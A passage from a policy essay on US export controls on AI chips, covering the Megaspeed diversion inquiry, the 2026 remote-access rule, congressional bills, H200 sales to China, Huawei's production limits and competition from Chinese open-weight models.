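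What happened next is disputed. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) summarizes a New York Times report, citing unnamed officials, that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025 and said he had permission from Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS. It adds that the case later moved to the Justice Department at that department's request, and it quotes Commerce's reply that it acted "strictly by the book". *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the allegation more bluntly. The joint statement says only that Justice took the lead after the June inspection and does not mention the August contact, so only the unnamed officials link the transfer to pressure from Nvidia.

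Nvidia said in 2025 that its own inquiry had given it no reason to believe Megaspeed was diverting chips. Megaspeed says it complies with American law and does "lawful business" (The Straits Times, *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*, 2026).

The case became a national scandal in autumn 2026, when the press reported that American authorities suspected Alice Huang of working for Chinese intelligence and that Jensen Huang had had a relationship with her. China called the spying claims "groundless". Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later. Hours after his return, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

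The listing covers Megaspeed and six other entities in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Anyone who wants to sell them goods subject to US export controls now needs a licence, which BIS will refuse by default. BIS justified the listing by citing a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved" in diversion. As Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out, that is not a finding that diversion occurred. US prosecutors had not publicly charged Megaspeed by 1 December.

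Even if Megaspeed turns out to be innocent, the case exposes a weakness in US export controls. When Megaspeed was buying, exports of these chips to Singapore and Malaysia needed no licence, so no American official had to approve a $4.8 billion customer. The only check before the sale was Nvidia's own, and Nvidia had a strong commercial reason to accept the order.

### Renting chips instead of smuggling them

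The November 2026 rule limits how much compute Chinese companies can rent from data centres abroad. It applies to data centres "wherever located" if the customer, or the customer's ultimate parent company, has its headquarters in Country Group D:5 or Macau. Some press reports have wrongly described it as a rule about data centres inside arms-embargoed countries.

An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides significant compute to such customers. According to Morrison Foerster, "significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP. That is about 760 H100-class chips, at 15,840 TPP each, or fewer than 380 Blackwell chips.

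This threshold is low for training. A cluster of 760 H100s running at 40% of its rated speed performs about 3 × 10^17 operations a second, so it would take more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations, the level at which the Diffusion Rule began to control model weights. A Chinese developer that wants to train a leading model abroad therefore needs far more chips than it can rent without a licence.

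The limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, which share resources and balance work across a network. Training a large model is hard on chips that are not closely connected, so this definition should cover most attempts to split up a training run. Running a finished model across separate sites is easier, so a Chinese company might rent 700 chips at each of ten unconnected sites and serve millions of users without exceeding the limit at any of them.

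The rule also applies if a data centre starts renting large amounts of compute to Chinese companies after its chips arrive. The owner, operator or other party making the transfer then needs a licence. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". BIS will judge applications case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial for companies on the Entity List. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about the legal status of past rentals to Chinese companies "contestable" and advises operators to assess their enforcement risk.

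The exemption for commercial recommender systems will be hard to police because the same chips can train language models. An operator that relies on the exemption has to know both who its customer is and what the customer is running.

To curb smuggling, the rule adds a licence requirement for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. If it had existed in 2023, Megaspeed's suppliers would have needed a licence to ship to Singapore or Malaysia. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The exemption makes sense for a company like Microsoft, which American courts can easily reach. But Hao Global was also American, so nationality is a poor substitute for checking what a company does.

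The Bureau of Industry and Security said in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. This is an odd thing for a regulator to announce about its own rule. The release came a week after the reports about the halted Megaspeed inquiry.

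### The bills in Congress

An administration can drop a BIS rule with a press release, as happened with the Diffusion Rule in 2025. Several members of Congress want to write chip controls into law, which would make them harder to undo. They are trying to do this through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

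| Bill | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months; give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips; restrict remote access | Leaders agreed to include it in the defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad | Leaders agreed to include it in the defence bill |
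| Remote Access Security Act | Give BIS explicit power to control remote use of chips as it controls exports | Passed the House in January 2026; not among the bills chosen for the defence bill |
| GAIN AI Act | Make chip companies offer chips to American buyers before selling to China | Dropped from the 2025 defence bill |

A third bill due to join the package, the MATCH Act, deals with the machines that make chips.

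The Remote Access Security Act may matter less now, because the AI Overwatch Act also addresses Chinese companies that use overseas data centres. The GAIN AI Act failed after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support. Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored it and now champions the AI Overwatch Act, told Huang at the December hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting his bill and was now claiming to support it.

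The Megaspeed case increased support in Congress for limiting chip exports to China. On 12 November, the day Huang resigned, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that consensus was growing in Congress for such limits, according to a Reuters report in The Korea Times, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time. Politico called this "a significant endorsement", according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal says that Scott's was the last approval the package needed.

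None of this was law yet. Congressional leaders had not released the final text by 4 December, and a few days later Banks was still urging the Senate to pass it, as Prokerala's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reports. The same article cites a Reagan Institute survey in which 57% of Americans supported strict limits on selling the most advanced AI chips to China and 36% opposed them.

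### Whether tighter controls would work

Security think tanks argue that smuggling undoes much of what the controls achieve, and that the government has spent very little on stopping it. CNAS pointed out in 2025 that BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. CNAS recommended more enforcement staff, rewards for whistleblowers and chips whose location can be verified.

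David Sacks, the White House adviser, said that an inspector could check for diversion by visiting a data centre and counting the server racks, which stand eight feet tall and weigh two tons. He is right that AI servers are harder to hide than loose chips. But somebody has to make the visit, and BIS inspected Megaspeed only after the company had bought billions of dollars of hardware. Counting racks also does not show who is renting them.

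Location checks would reduce the need for visits. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, which signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, the signal had at most 2.5 milliseconds to travel each way, so the chip must be within 750 kilometres of the server. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres away. A slow reply proves much less, since network delays can also cause one, but inspectors can use it to decide where to look first.

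The Chip Security Act might not require anything this rigorous. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer with no legal training, quotes the text that a House committee passed in March. That version would let Commerce choose from several kinds of security mechanism, including "periodic on-site audits", and give it up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman objects that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, because a smuggler who knows the date can prepare. This is a good objection, and Commerce could meet it when it writes the detailed rules, without Congress changing the bill.

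Opponents also worry about economic harm. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, argued that the defence bill should leave out chip rules to avoid harming the American chip industry. Beijing has called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Honest customers would face slower deliveries and more questions about their owners, and some may not want hardware that reports its location to a foreign government.

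The claim that tracking is impractical has become harder to defend. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" customers (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American government audits. Nvidia could presumably have required the same of Megaspeed in 2023 if it had wanted to, or if the government had made it a condition of sale.

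The more serious objection is that BIS may lack the capacity to enforce the November rule, which requires it to review licence applications for five more countries and police chip rentals worldwide. A Chinese customer can conceal its identity by renting through a shell company, and location checks can't detect this because the rented chips are where they should be. BIS will depend on data centre operators to investigate their own customers, as it depended on Nvidia to investigate Megaspeed.

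## Chip sales to China and whether Huawei could replace American supply

Since 2025 Washington has licensed American companies to sell some advanced chips directly to China. Nvidia argues that China will otherwise buy from Huawei, the telecoms company that designs the leading Chinese AI chips, and that Huawei will then compete with American suppliers everywhere else. Critics of the Diffusion Rule predicted that countries like Poland would also buy from Huawei if American supply were restricted, so Huawei's capacity to supply chips is relevant to export policy toward those countries as well.

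### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China, keeping its processing power low enough that it didn't need a licence under the Biden administration's 2023 limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence anyway, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge. Officials reversed course in July, after Jensen Huang lobbied the president, and in August they announced that the government would take 15% of the proceeds. Fortune (2025) reported that, at the end of August, the government had not yet published a regulation to put this into effect.

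The reversal produced few sales. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told investors in August that H20 sales could reach $2 billion to $5 billion in the next quarter, according to a transcript on AlphaStreet. According to VectorShift's summary of the following call, sales were only about $50 million because of geopolitics and stronger Chinese competition.

On 8 December 2025 Trump allowed sales to China of much more powerful chips, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, in exchange for 25% of the proceeds. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. The bureau now reviews applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. An American lab must test samples before export, and the buyer must screen its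 remote users. Sales of each model to China can't exceed half the number shipped to American customers.

The chips travel through the United States so that the government can collect its 25% as a tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The Constitution forbids taxes on exports but not on imports. This probably explains why, under the January rule, BIS would consider an H200 for Alibaba in China if it came from the United States, but would presume denial if the same chip came straight from Taiwan.

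Approvals then far exceeded deliveries. Companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). If each chip matched an H200, the approved total would be almost 18 times the Diffusion Rule's three-year cap for an ordinary second-tier country. Nvidia had permission to sell 75,000 chips each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, but the May 2026 records mark the approved chips as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

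Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. In July he told Congress that "very few" H200s had reached China, Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters. Sales then picked up, and Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, in the quarter to late October, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). That is about 2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the quarter, or 60,000 to 80,000 chips at $30,000 to $40,000 each.

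Nvidia said in November that it had stopped these shipments. As of early December, BIS could still license the H200, but Blackwell chips remained off limits.

### How the chips compare

The H20 looks weak if judged only by total processing performance (TPP), so the table also lists memory, using the manufacturers' published specifications. Huawei's main AI chip in 2025 was the Ascend 910C.

| Chip | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth | US policy on sales to China |
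|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | Case by case |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,840 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 256 GB | 6.0 TB/s | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 192 GB | 8.0 TB/s | Presumption of denial |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 12,000 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | Not applicable |

Training a model is mostly arithmetic, so TPP is a good guide to a chip's value for training. Running a finished model for a single user depends more on how fast the chip can read its memory, because it has to read the model's weights to write each word or part of a word. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 70 gigabytes. An H20 can read that about 57 times a second, an H200 about 69 times and a 910C about 46 times. The H20 is therefore faster than Huawei's 910C for this job, although it has a fifth of the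 TPP.

The H200 is a bigger concession because it is good at both jobs and has 6.7 times the H20's TPP. The Trump administration defends the sales by saying the chips are generations behind the latest technology, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). That is true of the H200, since Nvidia has already shipped Vera Rubin, the successor to Blackwell. But Chinese buyers compare the H200 with Huawei's chips, and it beats the 910C in every column of the table.

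### Nvidia's argument

Huang says that keeping Nvidia out of China would surrender the market to Chinese products that can now do much of what Nvidia's chips do, according to New York Times reporting quoted in Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*. He has estimated that market at about $50 billion a year. His argument is strongest on how Huawei would improve. Designing a chip and learning to manufacture it reliably cost a great deal of money before the first sale. Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia help pay those costs when they buy Huawei's chips instead, and Huawei can then sell abroad at a lower price.

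Software makes the effect larger. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Moving to Huawei's equivalent, CANN, means rewriting code and putting up with bugs, so few would switch by choice. But Huang often says that about half the world's AI researchers are Chinese, and if they have to use CANN, they will fix its faults and publish models that run well on Huawei's chips. A ministry in Jakarta could then buy a Huawei system that already works, and the United States would lose influence over technical standards and the power to attach conditions to the sale.

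David Sacks argued that selling to China discourages Huawei from redoubling its efforts to catch up. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, called this argument a "fantasy", according to BusinessWorld's *Trump’s greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*.

American sales would hold Huawei back only if Chinese customers bought American chips instead of Huawei's, and neither Huang nor Sacks has shown that they would. If these customers are short of compute, they will buy everything that Huawei and its American competitors can deliver, and Huawei's income will hardly change.

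### Anthropic's argument and the dispute with Nvidia

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, thinks China is short of compute and that the United States should keep it that way. In January 2025, after the Chinese developer DeepSeek had matched some American models at low cost, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that cheaper training does not reduce demand for chips, because developers spend the savings on a more capable model. China has excellent engineers, he said, so its access to millions of chips will largely decide whether it can match the United States. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had also said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip embargo, not money.

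Nvidia and Anthropic have argued about this in public ever since. In spring 2025 Anthropic called for a stricter version of the Diffusion Rule and mentioned smugglers who hid chips in fake pregnancy bumps or packed them with live lobsters. Nvidia dismissed these as tall tales and said American companies should focus on innovation. That June, Huang said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI. Nvidia agreed in November to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, but two months later Amodei compared selling H200s to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

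The comparison is overblown, because most H200s would run shopping sites and chatbots. On smuggling, Anthropic was closer to the truth than Nvidia. Both companies have money at stake, since Nvidia wants the Chinese market and Anthropic competes with the developers who would use the chips. Even so, Anthropic was the notable exception when trade groups for the big AI companies lobbied against new chip controls in 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

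Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, argues in *Jensen Huang Really Liked Selling China Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that giving China more compute makes American developers race harder and makes sensible AI policy more difficult. This would be a reason against the sales even if they slowed Huawei down.

Democrats in Congress have mostly criticised Trump for bargaining over export controls. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, Senate leader Chuck Schumer said that Trump was the first president to have "negotiated away our export controls". Senator Elizabeth Warren said that Congress should set the policy and that Huang should be "nowhere near the negotiating table". The White House replied that the Biden administration had let critical technologies flow overseas. Biden allowed sales of the H20 but not of any chip comparable to the H200. Many Republicans have objected too. In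 March, Warren and the Republican senator Jim Banks asked Commerce to reconsider Nvidia's licences, according to IANS's *US senators push tougher China AI chip curbs* (2026).

### What Huawei can make

Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Outside analysts thought the number was much higher, partly because Huawei had obtained at least two million processor dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, through intermediaries. Each Huawei 910C chip uses two dies. People familiar with Huawei's plans told Bloomberg that it intended to make about 600,000 of the 910C chips in 2026.

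Huawei planned to produce 600,000 of its main chip for the year, which at about 12,000 TPP each equal some 456,000 H200s. The 879,000 chips that BIS approved for China would have provided almost twice as much compute, and the 3.4 million that American companies asked to sell would have provided more than seven times as much. Sellers may ask for more than their customers will order, but even a quarter of the 3.4 million would provide more compute than Huawei's planned output.

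Huawei may have missed its target, because two shortages limit its production. SMIC, its Chinese manufacturer, can't buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, so it has to repeat steps on older machines, which takes longer and spoils more chips. Huawei also needs high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that sit beside the processor, and the United States restricted sales of it to China in December 2024. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in September 2025 that CXMT, the main Chinese supplier, would make enough of this memory in 2026 for only 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips.

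Huawei's product plan, published the same month, is further evidence of the difficulty. Its 950 series, due in 2026, has a TPP of about 8,000, a third less than the 910C. TPP slightly understates the chips' usefulness, because they handle the compact number formats that newer models use. Huawei also makes up for weak chips by linking hundreds of them together, but this takes far more electricity and uses up the scarce chips faster.

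Chris McGuire, a former Biden official at the Council on Foreign Relations, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei would produce 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, even on generous assumptions about Huawei's output. A rough calculation from Nvidia's latest results gives a similar figure. If only half of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in quarterly data-centre revenue came from chips, at $40,000 each, it sold about 1.3 million chips that quarter. If each had the total processing performance (TPP) of a B200, then at that pace 600,000 Huawei 910Cs a year would provide just under 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's chips.

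These estimates of Huawei's output were all made before 2026, and Huawei could have exceeded them. But it would have to exceed them many times over to replace American supply. If the UAE's reported quota of 500,000 chips a year were all B200s, one year's quota would provide as much computing power as two and a half years of Huawei's planned 910C production. Matching it would take all of that production, leaving no 910Cs for Chinese companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance.

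Small orders would take up little of Huawei's supply. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project with 3,000 Ascend chips, then withdrew the statement, and Huawei said it had not sold any there. An order of that size is 0.5% of the 2026 target. China could put 5,000 chips in each of ten countries with about 8% of a year's output, if it thought the influence was worth having fewer chips at home. So the prediction that buyers will turn to Huawei is wrong for the enormous data centres in the Gulf, but much more plausible for a government that wants one modest national cluster.

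### China's response

China's government has discouraged companies from buying the chips that Washington has approved for sale. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in the H20, and officials then urged companies to avoid the chip. In November Reuters reported that new data centres with state funding had to use Chinese chips. Technopolis News reported that customers were turning down most H200 deliveries in 2026 before Nvidia halted them. It cites Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher, who thinks Beijing puts a guaranteed market for Chinese chipmakers ahead of access to Nvidia's better hardware.

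Beijing guaranteed Huawei customers even while American chips were on offer, which counts against the market-share argument that Chinese companies buy from Huawei mainly because of American refusals to sell. Sacks himself said in December 2025 that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). Huang can reasonably answer that Beijing learned from years of American controls not to depend on Nvidia. But China set up its national chip investment fund in 2014, long before those controls. Press reports in late 2025 put its planned new incentives for the industry at up to $70 billion, and a few billion dollars of H200 sales would not have changed its policy of supporting domestic chipmakers.

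Chinese companies could rent better Nvidia chips abroad, so weak H200 sales do not prove that Huawei's chips are good enough. Technopolis News reported a forecast by Jefferies, an investment bank, that the November 2026 rule on remote access could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in a year. Licensed sales to China were running at less than $10 billion a year. The same article says that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on banned Grace Blackwell chips. If so, China's best developers kept using Nvidia's hardware and software throughout the years when the controls were said to be driving them away.

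China has offered other countries cooperation and AI models more than chips. In July 2025, three days after the White House published its AI Action Plan, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation and promised to share Chinese technology with developing countries. This approach is consistent with Nvidia's warning about standards, since China plainly wants to shape them. It is also consistent with China's shortage of chips, since models cost almost nothing to copy.

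### Competition through open-weight models

Chinese developers already lead in open-weight models, and companies around the world use their models, including many in the United States. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company's customer service agent relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen because it was fast and cheap. Open release suits developers who are short of compute, because users run the models on their own chips.

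Nvidia's argument about market share works better for open models than for chips, because any number of people can download Qwen, while Huawei can't supply chips to everyone. Engineers learn Qwen's quirks and build products on it, as they did with CUDA. Chinese developers can also tune their models for Huawei's hardware. DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp model, released in September 2025, ran on Huawei's Ascend chips from the first day. A free Chinese model on a small Huawei cluster is a more realistic rival to an American full-stack package than a giant Huawei data centre.

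This supports the case for American open-weight releases. Many governments want a model that runs on their own servers, where no foreign company can read the data or cut off access. If the American package offers only closed models, these buyers may run Chinese models on American chips. The AI Action Plan encouraged open releases partly for this reason, and OpenAI and Nvidia have both published open-weight models. Offering an American alternative to Chinese models also has a security benefit. In 2025 tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, agents built on a DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely than those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker.

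However, a developer can't take back an open-weight model after releasing it. Anyone can remove its safeguards, and Chinese laboratories can study it and build on it. Giving away a strong model also costs the developer sales that would pay for the next one. An open model doesn't tie its users to American hardware, since they can adapt it to run on Huawei's Ascend chips. Chinese developers would learn the most from an American model that is clearly better than the best Chinese one, which is also the kind that would win the most users.

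American companies could limit that risk by releasing models about as good as the best Chinese open ones and keeping their strongest models closed. The Diffusion Rule used a similar threshold when it exempted closed models weaker than the best open one. China would learn little from such releases, and foreign buyers would have an American option. But the companies would have to keep releasing stronger models as Chinese ones improved, and some might eventually be too dangerous for anyone to publish.
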